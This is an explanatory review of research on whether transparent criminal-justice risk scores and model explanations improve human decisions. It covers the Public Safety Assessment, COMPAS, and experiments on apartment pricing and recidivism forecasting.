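# Do transparent risk scores improve human decisions? Evidence from experiments and courts

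## What is a transparent risk score, and how is it supposed to help the person who uses it?

A risk score is a number that ranks people by the estimated chance of an outcome such as a new arrest or a missed court date. Criminal courts in the United States and several other countries give these scores to officials who make decisions about defendants and prisoners. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and on what conditions. The score estimates the chance that the defendant will miss a hearing or be arrested again before trial. After a conviction, a judge choosing a sentence gets an estimate of the chance of reoffending. A parole board may later use an estimate of the chance of a new offence or a breach of parole conditions to help decide whether to release a prisoner early. The official makes the final decision each time, and risk is only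 one consideration, especially at sentencing, where judges also weigh what the offender deserves and what will deter others.

A model is transparent if the user can see and work through its inputs and weights. Some arguments for transparency concern defendants' legal rights and outside auditing. Another is that officials who can see how a score is calculated will use it better and notice when it is wrong.

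### Scoring one defendant by hand

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a published point score for pretrial hearings, is a prominent example of a transparent model. According to the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016), researchers searched 1.5 million cases from about 300 US jurisdictions for the factors that best predicted trouble before trial and chose nine, which do not include race, ethnicity or geography. The weights come from logistic regression, a standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes. The developers simplified them to make scoring easier, according to a fact sheet from Stanford Law School (2019).

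Suppose police have arrested a 22-year-old man for shoplifting. He has another charge pending, one earlier misdemeanor conviction and one missed court date from last year. He has no felony or violent convictions and has never received a jail or prison sentence. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, the organisation that supports the tool's users, lists the points in *Public Safety Assessment* (2020). His add up as follows.

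| Fact about the defendant | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
| Charge pending at arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One missed court date in the past two years | 2 | 1 | – |
| Total points | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Result on the judge's report | 4 out of 6 | 5 out of 6 | no violence flag |

The arithmetic shows that the pending charge accounts for three of his seven points for a new arrest. If he had been arrested after his 23rd birthday, he would have had five points and a score of 4.

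Under Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022), courts must calculate the scores with software, not by hand, because people make mistakes. Every report must also list the person's result on each of the nine factors next to the three scores, so the judge can still see what the scores are based on.

A recommendation is the action attached to a score, such as "release", and for the PSA it comes from a separate local policy. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works* calls this policy a Release Conditions Matrix, a grid that matches scores to conditions of release. Each local system must write its own matrix before using the tool, so two counties can attach different recommendations to the same score of 5 out of 6. An override is a decision that departs from the recommendation. A judge who jails a man when the recommendation is release has overridden it,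 even if she agrees with the score and just thinks the local matrix is too lenient.

### Black boxes, and explanations added afterwards

The user of a black-box model sees its output but not how the model produced it. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, notes that a model can be a black box because it is too complicated for anyone to follow or because its owner keeps it secret. COMPAS, a commercial score used for bail and parole decisions, is secret, but its documentation suggests that people could follow the model if the company published it. In courts, secrecy seems to be a more common obstacle than complexity. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk scores and judges, report that most instruments in use appear to rely on older statistical methods. They found only one in use that relies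 on advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

An explanation is added information about why a model gave its output in one case. For a black box, analysts usually produce it by building a second, simpler model that imitates the first. The imitation can match the outputs closely and still misdescribe how the first model calculates them. Rudin's example is the 2016 investigation of COMPAS by the news organisation ProPublica, which fitted a simple linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race carried weight in that model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so an imitation can put weight on race even if the original never uses it. Rudin adds that an explanation that was faithful everywhere would be the model itself, making the black box unnecessary. The PSA needs no separate explanation of this kind because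 its table of points is the calculation.

### Does a simple model cost accuracy?

Rudin argues that courts usually do not have to give up accuracy to use a transparent model instead of a black box when they predict from crime records. These records are tables of meaningful facts, such as age and number of past arrests. Once such data is well prepared, complex and simple algorithms tend to perform about equally. Her explanation is that a finite set of records leaves many different models almost tied for best, and when that group is large, it probably includes a simple model. One example is a short rule list that predicts an arrest within two years for a man aged 18 to 20, anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, its rates of correct and mistaken predictions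 were about the same as those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2020), a team that included Rudin, ran a broader test in *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism*, using records from Broward County and Kentucky and covering six types of crime over two time spans. They compared models by AUC, the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen person who reoffends above a randomly chosen person who does not; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For two-year predictions, the AUCs of the best readable models and the best black boxes differed by 0.003 to 0.017 in Broward and by 0.007 to 0.009 in Kentucky.

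Those gaps are small, but the strongest readable models were often not tables that a judge could add up. One of the good performers in Kentucky had 28 separate terms and was easiest to read from a set of charts. The team's three-line point tables did somewhat worse there, and one of them fell just behind the PSA on two-year general reoffending. Other data give the general claim less support. *Accuracy, Fairness, and Interpretability of Machine Learning Criminal Recidivism Models* (Ingram, Gursoy and Kakadiaris, 2022) used parole records from Georgia and found trade-offs, with no model best on every criterion. One dataset with a trade-off does not refute Rudin's claim that accuracy need not suffer, but a court would still have to check its own data.

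All of this concerns the model. Wang and colleagues compared predictions with outcomes, and no judge took part. Rudin also makes claims about users, which are more relevant here. She suspects many judges do not know that COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current charge. With an open model, they could see that. She also argues that an open model makes it easier to combine the score with facts outside the database.

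Suppose the invented defendant missed last year's hearing because he was in hospital. A judge who has the table can see that the missed date added two points for failure to appear and one for new arrest. Without those points, he would score 3 instead of 4 for failure to appear, and 4 instead of 5 for new arrest. A judge who sees only "5 out of 6" also knows about the hospital, but can't tell how much the missed date counted. This is a good argument for what a careful judge could do, but Rudin supports it by reasoning about the tools, without an experiment on judges.

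Her point about typing errors applies to any short form, including one used for a secret nine-factor score. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries will contain at least one error about 73% of the time, compared with about 9% for a form with nine.

### Three questions about any score

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi sort the research into studies of whether the score predicts the outcome, whether it predicts better than a judge, and whether the judge decides better with it.

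Risk scores predict moderately well. One systematic review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi draw on covered six pretrial instruments, including the PSA and COMPAS, and found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. For sentencing instruments, studies with more than 500 people found AUCs from 0.57 to 0.75. In pairs of one person who reoffends and one who doesn't, a score with an AUC of 0.70 ranks the wrong person as riskier about three times in ten. Researchers prefer AUC to plain accuracy because a useless model can be highly accurate when the outcome is rare. If fewer than 5% of people reoffend, a model that never predicts reoffending is right more than 95% of the time.

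This doesn't show that the score predicts better than the judge, who reads the same file and also sees the person in court. Some of what she sees is informative and some is noise, so it could make her predictions better or worse. Even a score that predicts better than she does might not improve her decisions. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm on past bail cases and simulated letting it make the release decisions. They estimated that it could have cut the crime rate, mostly missed court dates, by up to 24.7%, or the number of people in jail by up to 41.9%. But the simulation replaced the judges with the algorithm. A real judge who is given a score may ignore it, follow it only where it agrees with her, or override it in exactly the cases where it is right. Testing whether the score helps her requires comparing decisions made with and without it, as the one randomised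 field trial of the PSA did.

Transparency belongs to this last question, since its supposed benefit passes through a person.

### Breaking the benefit into parts

Transparency is supposed to help people in three ways, which researchers can test separately. A person who can see how a model works should be able to predict its output, follow it when it is right, and reject it when it is wrong. Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the next. A judge could add up PSA points correctly and still not know which totals will mislead her.

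Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, review how researchers measure overreliance, which means following a model's advice when it is wrong, and underreliance, which means rejecting it when it is right. They warn against measuring trust instead, because a person may report great trust in a system and still be unable to tell its good advice from its bad, or may distrust it and have to rely on it anyway.

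Both failures feed into one number, the accuracy of the person and the model together. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, observe that in a yes-or-no task a final decision can be correct in only two ways: the person follows right advice or overrides wrong advice. Let q be the share of advice that is right, a the rate at which the person follows right advice, and c the rate at which the person corrects wrong advice. Then

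joint accuracy = q·a + (1 − q)·c

Suppose a designer makes the model transparent, and the person's accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.75 when the model is right (a) but falls from 0.40 to 0.35 when the model is wrong (c). If the model is right 80% of the time, joint accuracy rises from 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.64 to 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.67. If the model is right half the time, joint accuracy stays at 0.55, since 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.40 and 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.35 are equal.

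The same change in behaviour raises accuracy by three points with the better model and not at all with the coin-flip model. The person now accepts right advice five points more often, but she also accepts wrong advice 65% of the time, up from 60%, so she catches fewer of the model's mistakes. She defers to the model more without getting better at telling right advice from wrong. Schoeffer and colleagues prove that when people cannot tell the two apart, their expected accuracy still rises linearly with the share of advice they follow, provided the model beats chance. A rise in accuracy alone therefore cannot show that people catch more mistakes.

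With q at 0.8, the model alone scores 0.80, well above the pair's 0.67. Complementary performance, where a person and a model together do better than either alone, requires at least that the person make more good overrides than bad ones. Someone who rejects a quarter of the model's correct advice makes bad overrides in 20% of all cases. The model's advice is wrong in only 20% of cases, so even if she corrected every error, she would only match the model.

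Researchers also use "overreliance" for an overall tendency. Schoeffer and colleagues suggest that a person over-relies when she follows a larger share of advice than the share that is right. By that measure, the person in the example under-relies, because she follows 73% of the advice from a model that is right 80% of the time, even though she accepts most of its errors. Raees and Papangelis count case by case, which reveals those errors.

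Calling a risk score "right" is also a simplification. If a score puts someone's chance of rearrest at 30% and police do rearrest him, the score was not necessarily wrong. To count correct and incorrect predictions, researchers have to choose a cut-off above which a score counts as predicting rearrest, and that choice depends partly on which error they consider worse.

### The outcomes nobody sees

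Using the formula requires knowing which advice was right, and courts can observe that for only some defendants. A defendant held in jail cannot miss a hearing or commit a burglary outside, so these outcomes can be observed only for people who were released. This is called the selective labels problem, because an earlier decision determined which defendants have outcomes in the data. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) adds that when a judge sets bail, release also depends on whether the defendant can pay it, so money partly determines whose outcomes are recorded.

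Suppose 100 defendants have identical risk scores. A judge releases 60 and jails the other 40. Police rearrest 12 of the 60, a rate of 20%. If the 40 resemble the 60, then 8 of them would have been rearrested if released, and the true rate for the whole group is also 20%. But perhaps the judge jailed the 40 because of something she noticed in court, and 20 of them would have been rearrested. Then the true rate is 32%. The court's records would be the same in both cases, so if the recommendation was to release all 100, we can't tell from the records whether the judge's 40 overrides were good decisions.

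Researchers can't safely assume that jailed defendants resemble released ones because, as *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) explains, judges probably act on private information that the recorded data do not fully capture. Kleinberg and colleagues partly got around this problem by studying courts that assigned cases to judges at random, so that strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. Suppose a strict judge releases 60 of 100 defendants and police rearrest 12, while a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 similar defendants and police rearrest 25. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict judge would have released, the additional 30 people account for 13 of the rearrests, a rate of 43%. This is evidence about people whom the strict judge would have jailed, but researchers can only try out different assumptions about the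 10 whom even the lenient judge jailed.

Laboratory experiments partly share this problem, because experimenters can check a participant's forecast against what actually happened only for people whom a judge released.

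## Do people catch a model's mistakes more often when they can see how it works?

Apartment sales avoid the selective labels problem because every sale has a price that researchers can compare with a forecast. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) used such sales to study what people do with a model when they can see how it works. Across four experiments, they asked 3,800 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to estimate the sale prices of apartments on Manhattan's Upper West Side, usually with a model's help.

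The team preregistered all four experiments, recording their hypotheses before collecting data. For the first, they predicted only that the groups would differ in how well they caught mistakes, since a person who understands a model might spot its errors sooner or might trust it more. They suspected, though, that visible weights would help.

### Same prices, different presentation

The first experiment randomly assigned 1,250 people to five groups. One group worked without a model. The other four had a model that used either two facts about each apartment (bathrooms and square footage) or eight, with its weights either shown or hidden. The six other facts were bedrooms, total rooms, days on the market, maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school.

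Everyone saw all eight facts about every apartment, even if their model used only two. With one exception, everyone who had a model also saw the same predicted price for each apartment. The researchers did this by fitting the two-feature model, reusing its weights in the eight-feature model, and picking apartments for which the two predictions matched after rounding to the nearest $100,000. Any difference between the groups therefore had to come from how the model was presented. Comparing a real points table with a real black box would not isolate the effect of presentation, because the two would also give different advice.

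Participants first practised on ten apartments and learned the true price after each one. Then came twelve new apartments without feedback. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and gave their own estimate of the sale price. If m is the model's price, g the person's guess at it and u her own final estimate, the three measures are:

- **Simulation error**, |m − g|: how badly she predicts the model's output.
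- **Deviation**, |m − u|, on the ten ordinary apartments: how far she departs from a model that usually does better than she does.
- **Correction**, the same distance |m − u| on two unusual apartments that the model priced far too high. Here a larger distance is better.

Even on the ordinary apartments, the two-feature model's errors ranged from $560,000 too low to $331,000 too high. But its average error was smaller than the participants', so they would have been more accurate if they had followed it more closely.

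### The apartment with three bathrooms

In an earlier version of the paper under the same title, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) reproduce the instructions for people who saw the two-feature model's weights. Each bathroom adds $350,000, each square foot adds $1,000, and the model then subtracts $260,000. One of the unusual apartments had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet:

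3 × $350,000 + 726 × $1,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000

Participants saw a model price of $1.5 million for this apartment. The model would price the same apartment at $816,000 with one bathroom, so it adds about $700,000 for two extra bathrooms that take space from the other rooms. The researchers invented the apartment, so it has no true price. The other unusual apartment was real, with one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet. The two-feature model priced it at $1.19 million, but it had sold for $649,000.

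A person who could see the model's weights could do this calculation and see how much each feature contributed to the predicted price. She could also see the number of bedrooms, which the two-feature model ignored. Like the judge who knows that a defendant missed his hearing because he was in hospital, she had relevant information that the model did not use.

People who saw the two-feature model's weights priced the three-bathroom apartment at $1.48 million on average, closer to the model's price than any other group. Across both model sizes, people with visible weights corrected the error less than people with a black box. The published variance tables imply that this difference was modest, with visible weights leaving people about $37,000 closer to the model's price and accounting for less than 1% of the variation in how far people departed from it. All four groups with a model also priced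 the apartment higher than the group without one, so the error influenced people with a black box too.

The evidence from the real two-bathroom apartment is less clear. People who could see the model's weights gave estimates further from the true sale price than the black-box groups did, but they did not differ significantly from those groups in how far their estimates were from the model's price.

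### Better at predicting the model, no better at using it

Seeing the model's weights helped people predict its output only when there were two weights. The group that saw two had the lowest average error, and the group that saw eight had the highest, worse even than people who saw no weights. The gap between the best and worst groups was $129,000. One of the eight weights was negative, so more rooms lowered the predicted price, which may have confused people.

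Predicting the model's estimates more accurately did not lead people to use the model better. On the ordinary apartments, people who saw the weights of the two-feature model followed it no more closely than people who had the eight-feature black box. The four groups' final estimates were almost equally accurate. Their average errors differed by at most $16,000, on apartments that sold for an average of $1.2 million. All four groups were more accurate than people without a model and less accurate than the model alone.

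People who saw the model's two weights rated their confidence in its predictions a quarter of a point higher, on a five-point scale, than people with the eight-feature black box did. Someone who measured only confidence would have concluded that transparency worked.

Manhattan prices are unfamiliar to most Americans, so participants may not have known which prices were unreasonable. For the second experiment, the researchers divided the prices by ten to match typical US housing and recruited 750 new people. This time they predicted that seeing the weights would make people worse at correcting the model. The main results held, but the difference in confidence disappeared. The model's prediction for the three-bathroom apartment was now $150,000, and the group that saw two weights answered $146,000 on average.

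### When people judge first

The third experiment, with 1,000 people, was originally meant to measure more accurately how far people follow advice. A final estimate close to the model's price might mean that the person moved towards it, or that she already agreed. Researchers distinguish the two with a measure called weight of advice, which divides the change in a person's estimate by the gap between her first estimate and the model's. Someone who first says $800,000, sees a model price of $1 million and settles on $900,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5.

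This requires a first estimate that the model has not influenced, which a pilot failed to get. People in the pilot alternated between making their own estimates and seeing the model's. Those who were shown the model's two weights gave first estimates closer to its price before they had seen that price, apparently because they had learned the formula from earlier apartments. This suggests that people can learn something from a transparent model. To keep the first estimates independent, the full experiment had people estimate all twelve prices before they heard that a model existed, and then go through the apartments again with its help.

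Weight of advice did not differ significantly in the registered comparison, between people who saw the weights of the two-feature model and people who used the eight-feature black box. Across both model sizes, however, people who saw the weights followed the model significantly more. Weight of advice averaged 0.64 in both groups that saw weights, against 0.55 for the two-feature black box. In the same kind of pooled comparison in the first experiment, people who saw weights departed slightly more from the model. The registered comparisons fit the claim that transparency does not make people follow a good model, but the pooled results differ between experiments instead of consistently showing no effect.

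The surprise was in the unusual apartments. People with visible weights now corrected the model's errors about as well as everyone else.

### Overload or anchoring?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offer two explanations for why the harm appeared in the first two experiments but not the third. One is information overload. A screen full of weights distracts people from the apartment's details, so they overlook the three bathrooms. In the third experiment, they had already studied every apartment before the model appeared on the screen.

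The other explanation is anchoring, the tendency to stay near a number you have just seen. In the first two experiments, people gave their final estimate while their own guess at the model's output was still on the screen. Those who saw the model's two weights could guess its inflated price quite well, so they had a high number in front of them. People who saw a black box seem to have assumed that the model would account for the odd layout, and they guessed lower. In the third experiment, the number on the screen was instead the person's own first estimate of the sale price.

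In the fourth experiment, the researchers dropped the guessing step, which also removed the difference in anchors. They gave 800 new people the two-feature model, half with visible weights and half as a black box. For the unusual apartments, half of each group also saw a warning in red to take the odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms into account. The researchers kept the three-bathroom apartment and added an even stranger one with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, which the model priced at $1.14 million before rounding.

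Without the warning, seeing the weights again made people worse at correcting both errors. With the warning, people corrected more overall, and seeing the weights no longer made a statistically significant difference. The table gives the results for the 726-square-foot apartment in all four experiments. The p-value is the chance of a gap at least this large if seeing the weights had no effect.

| Experiment | Participants | What changed | Correction with visible weights, compared with a black box |
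|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Original design | Worse (p = 0.003) |
| 2 | 750 | Typical US prices | Worse (p < 0.001) |
| 3 | 1,000 | Own estimates first | No significant difference (p = 0.847) |
| 4, no warning | 397 | No guessing of the model's output | Worse (p < 0.001) |
| 4, warning | 403 | Message about the odd layout | No significant difference (p = 0.996) |

The harm persisted without the guessing step, so anchoring on that guess cannot fully explain it, though anchoring may have added to the effect earlier. The evidence for information overload is decent but indirect, because nobody tracked where participants looked. A blunt warning might also lead everyone to give a lower price, regardless of what they had noticed themselves.

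The reported tests also do not prove that the warning made the difference. The team compared visible and hidden weights separately with and without the warning, and one comparison can be significant and the other not just by chance. A rough check using their test statistics, assuming the two comparisons were about equally precise, suggests that the warning shrank the gap between visible and hidden weights by about 2.6 standard errors for the 726-square-foot apartment, which would rarely happen by chance. For the 350-square-foot apartment, the gap shrank by only about 1.3 standard errors, which could easily be chance.

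Another possible explanation is that participants in the third experiment trusted the model less. Unlike participants in the other experiments, they practised without it, so they had not seen it do well on a series of ordinary apartments before it made a mistake.

### How far do the apartments generalise?

The large samples make the results precise for these apartments, but only three unusual apartments appeared across the four experiments. All three had too many bathrooms for their bedrooms, and the model overpriced all of them for the same reason. Nobody tested an apartment that the model underpriced, or an error caused by a wrong entry in the data. With so few cases, we can't tell how often seeing the weights would keep people from noticing a mistake in ordinary use.

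The participants were members of the public who assessed a handful of apartments in one sitting, for a flat fee of between $1.00 and $2.50 regardless of their accuracy. Judges have professional training, much more at stake and years to learn where a score goes wrong. They also have heavy caseloads and habits, so experience could reduce the harm or entrench it. Forecasting reoffending is a separate task, which other experiments have studied.

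The researchers' own experience is a point in favour of transparency. They found the flaw by reading the model's weights. They saw that it valued a bathroom at $350,000 regardless of anything else, so they knew what sort of apartment it would misprice badly. But they had time, expertise and a reason to look for errors, while their participants were estimating prices for one apartment after another.

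### Does the harm hold up in later tests?

The finding that transparency doesn't reliably help people catch a model's mistakes has held up better than the finding that it hurts. None of the later tests below found that seeing more of a model made people significantly worse at catching its errors. These tests are not exact replications, though, because the researchers changed the task, the model or the outcome.

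Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, responded to the 2018 version of the apartment study. They showed 796 people bar charts of the most important features in two models of Airbnb prices and asked which model would be more accurate. The number of features shown, from one to 19, had no detectable effect. As a control, some people saw charts with random bars. On one version of the data, people who saw the real weights of a simple linear model (ridge regression) chose correctly 55% of the time, compared with 50% for people who saw random bars. On the other version, the figures were 47% and 60%. Seeing the weights did not reliably help people choose the more accurate model. This is a different task from catching one bad prediction, but visible weights are supposed to help with both.

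*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) compared visible and hidden models more closely. In the preregistered experiment, 280 people predicted hourly bicycle rentals, with a bonus for accuracy. About half saw charts showing how each of six features, such as temperature and time of day, changed the model's forecast. Among participants who had to decide whether to use the model, 64% of those who had seen the charts chose it, compared with 60% of those who had not. Average errors were 109 and 116 bicycles, respectively, and neither difference was statistically significant.

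That is weak evidence that transparency does nothing. Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed 1,289 people to detect an effect this small reliably, and errors were slightly lower with the charts in every version of the task. People saw the charts only once before they started. The experiment did not single out hours when the model was badly wrong, so it does not test for the harm.

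*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that transparency is not generally harmful. A concept bottleneck model first detects features that people can recognise, such as time pressure in an email or a striped chest on a bird, and then uses only those features to calculate its answer. In two studies, 705 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, or sparrows as one of two species. Some saw only the model's answer, and others also saw which of six features it had detected. The model was wrong on two of every ten items.

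On the emails that the model got wrong, people who saw the detected features were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the model's answer. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.047), and there was no significant difference on the birds that the model got wrong. Even if the 13-point gain is real, it would raise overall accuracy by only 2.6 points (0.2 × 13), because the model was wrong on only a fifth of the emails. Overall accuracy on the emails was 83% with the features and 81% without, which was not a significant difference.

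Another group could change the features the model had detected and see its answer update. About a third never changed anything. The rest mostly changed features the model had got wrong, which suggests they were checking it sensibly. In the bird task, people who made changes were right 86% of the time, compared with 79% for people who saw only the answer. But they had chosen to use the option, so they may have been more careful to begin with. The same comparison in the email task showed no such gain.

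The two sets of experiments may have had different results because they involved different kinds of mistake. A person who reads that the model found no striped chest can look at the picture and see one. The facts about the three-bathroom apartment were all correct, so a person could catch the error only by thinking of something the formula left out. If so, a judge reading a PSA report should be better at catching a mistyped conviction than at noticing a circumstance the nine factors don't cover. Neither team varied the kind of mistake, so this explanation is a guess.

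## Do explanations help people predict who will reoffend?

A judge can check a conviction entered into the risk tool against the court file, but she can't check a forecast of the defendant's next two years this way, because much of what determines whether police arrest him again, such as whether he keeps his job, hasn't happened yet. An explanation would have to help her recognise wrong forecasts before the outcome is known.

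To test whether explanations help people predict who will reoffend, researchers need to compare people who predict without a risk score, people who see only the score, and people who see the score with an explanation. If an experiment leaves out the group that sees only the score, any improvement could come from the score rather than the explanation.

### How well do people predict on their own?

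In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) concluded that COMPAS was no more accurate than people with little or no criminal justice expertise. They recruited 400 people through Mechanical Turk and gave each 50 short descriptions of real defendants from Broward County. The descriptions covered sex, age, the current charge, and earlier adult and juvenile offences. Participants predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years, and then learned whether they were right. They were right 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. A formula that used only two facts about each defendant was nearly as accurate as COMPAS.

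As *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk* explains, a US court may exclude expert testimony that only repeats what lay people could work out for themselves, and several legal commentators have cited Dressel and Farid to argue that risk instruments add nothing to lay judgement.

Pooling the participants' answers raised their accuracy to 67%, according to Privacy International's *Study finds algorithm no better than random people at predicting recidivism*. Pooling helps because people make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. But a judge usually decides alone, so the participants' individual accuracy of 62% is the fairer comparison.

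In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) suspected that the task had been unusually easy because the short descriptions directed attention to the most predictive facts and the feedback let people learn as they went. Judges may never find out what happened to the people they released. The researchers ran four new experiments in which 645 people, randomly assigned to receive feedback or not, made 32,250 forecasts. Participants gave a probability, and the researchers counted anything above 50% as a prediction that the person would reoffend. The table shows the results for Broward County, with the repeat of the original task in the first row of figures. For people who received feedback, the table includes only the last ten of their 50 forecasts.

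| Outcome within two years | Share with that outcome | People, no feedback | People, with feedback | COMPAS | New statistical model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any new arrest | 48% | 62% | 64% | 65% | 68% |
| Arrest for a violent crime | 11% | 60% | 83% | 89% | 89% |

The original finding held for predictions of any new arrest, but people without feedback did far worse than the models at predicting arrests for violent crime, even though they had been told repeatedly that such arrests were rare. Among 100 defendants, about 11 were arrested for a violent crime, and people got about 40 forecasts wrong. At least 29 of those errors were false alarms, because people could have missed at most 11 arrests.

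Feedback raised accuracy on violent crime by 23 points, but people may not have learned to tell dangerous defendants from harmless ones. Someone who always predicted no arrest would have been right 89% of the time, as often as COMPAS. People who got feedback became less likely to predict an arrest as they went along, which was enough to raise their accuracy. Lin and colleagues suggest that regular feedback could correct judges' tendency to overestimate risk, but they expect that improving how judges rank defendants would be harder.

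The team also tested whether people predict better with more information, using records from a risk questionnaire called the Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R). Some participants saw only age, sex and past arrests, and others read about ten risk factors such as work, friends and drinking. Without feedback, people did little better with the longer descriptions, while a statistical model ranked defendants more accurately.

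In one group of probationers, the half that participants with the long descriptions rated as riskiest included 58% of those who later went back to prison or jail. Picking half at random would have included 50%. The riskiest half according to the LSI-R included 74%, and the riskiest half according to the new model included 80%. The added facts were all relevant, but people made little use of them. An explanation also gives people more information, so this result is a reason to doubt that they will use it well.

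Scientific American reported that researchers from the earlier study contested these results. The two papers' findings agree on the original task, though, and most of the experiments with scores and explanations resemble that task.

### What does a score add without an explanation?

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, built a pretrial risk model from data on 47,141 felony defendants whom courts had released. It used age, type of offence, past arrests, past convictions and past missed court dates, and its AUC of 0.67 was comparable to those of COMPAS and the PSA. They then asked 554 people to read 25 defendant profiles each and estimate the chance that each defendant would miss court or be arrested before trial. About 250 people saw only the profiles, and about 300 also saw the model's estimate, but with no explanation of it.

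Participants earned a bonus based on a formula that rewards honest probabilities. If p is the estimate, and y is 1 when the defendant missed court or was arrested and 0 when he did neither, then

reward = 1 − (p − y)²

An estimate of 20% earns 0.96 if nothing goes wrong and 0.36 if something does. Someone who says 50% every time always earns 0.75.

People without the score averaged 0.756, barely more than that. People with the score averaged 0.786, and the model alone averaged 0.807, so seeing the score gave people about 59% of the improvement they would have got by copying it. The share of trouble-free defendants whom people rated as likely to cause trouble fell from 17.7% to 14.8%, compared with 10.1% for the model.

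People often departed from the model's predictions, and on average this made their forecasts less accurate. They also had little sense of when to depart from them. Greater confidence in their own forecasts was associated with slightly worse performance, and their ratings of the model's accuracy had no detectable relationship with its actual accuracy on the cases they saw.

They also went above the model's estimate more often for black defendants (30%) than for white defendants (22%). Green and Chen found no significant effect of race itself on these departures after accounting for other facts about the defendant, such as prior arrests and convictions. Black defendants had more arrests and convictions on average, and people raised their estimates because of them even though the model had already counted them. Race did matter directly when the model's estimate was higher than the average estimate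 of people without a score. In those cases, people who saw the model's estimate moved about 68% of the way towards it for black defendants and 54% for white defendants (p = 0.02).

An explanation ought to prevent double counting by showing which facts the score already includes. For example, a judge who sees a 40% risk of reoffending and a long list of convictions may raise her own estimate to 50% if she doesn't know that the 40% already reflects those convictions.

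Both whether and when people see a score matter. In the apartment experiments, seeing a number on the screen may have pulled people's estimates towards it. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2021) tested for this with forecasts of rearrest and found that people did not anchor on the score. According to *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reanalyses the data, 531 lay people each judged 40 offenders sentenced in Pennsylvania. Some saw the model's prediction from the start, while others made their own first and could revise it after seeing the model's.

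Fogliato and colleagues also found that people often predicted a rearrest even when they thought its probability was well below 50%. Someone who predicts a rearrest at 35% may have estimated the risk accurately but be more worried about missing a reoffender than about raising a false alarm. In experiments that collect only yes-or-no answers, this caution counts as poor prediction.

### Does explaining the score help?

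Green and Chen tested an explanation in their next experiment. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), 1,156 people forecast pretrial outcomes and 732 forecast whether borrowers would repay loans. Everyone judged 40 cases. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of six arrangements:

- no score
- the score alone
- the score already filled in as the answer, which the person could change
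- the person's own estimate first, then the score and a chance to revise
- the score with a list of the facts that had made it notably higher or lower
- the score, followed by the actual outcome after each answer

People did better with a score than without one in every arrangement except the one with feedback. People who saw explanations and people who saw the score alone both beat people who had no score, so that improvement can't be attributed to the explanations. The best results in both settings came from having people make their own estimate first, which gives them no information about how the model works. In the apartment experiments, recording their own estimates first also coincided with the disappearance of the harm from visible weights.

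People could not judge how accurate the model or their own forecasts were in any of the arrangements, including the one with an explanation. They also did not rely on the model more when it performed better. Racial differences in how they responded to the score remained in every arrangement, although Green and Chen had hoped the explanation would stop people from double counting.

Pretrial participants scored 0.768 on average across all six arrangements, compared with 0.803 for the model. Of the 300 defendants in the sample, 32.3% missed court or were arrested. Someone who knew only that rate and answered 30% for every defendant would have averaged about 0.781, which is better than the participants did as a group, even though most of them had a model's help.

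Oddly, feedback failed here even though it helped a lot in Lin and colleagues' violent-crime experiment. Perhaps it helped there because participants had no score and badly overestimated the risk, so they had an obvious error to correct. Green and Chen's participants had a score that already reflected how common bad outcomes were. Single outcomes could even mislead them, because police arrest some low-risk defendants even when the scores are accurate, and a person who reacts to each such arrest will abandon a good model. This is a guess, since the experiment wasn't designed to explain the result.

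In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020) used a simpler design to separate the effect of the score from that of the explanation. Half of their 300 participants predicted whether defendants in the COMPAS data would reoffend, and the other half used census records to guess whether a person's income was high or low. Within each half, 50 people worked alone, 50 saw a model's yes-or-no prediction, and 50 saw the prediction with an explanation. Everyone judged 50 cases and learned the right answer after each one.

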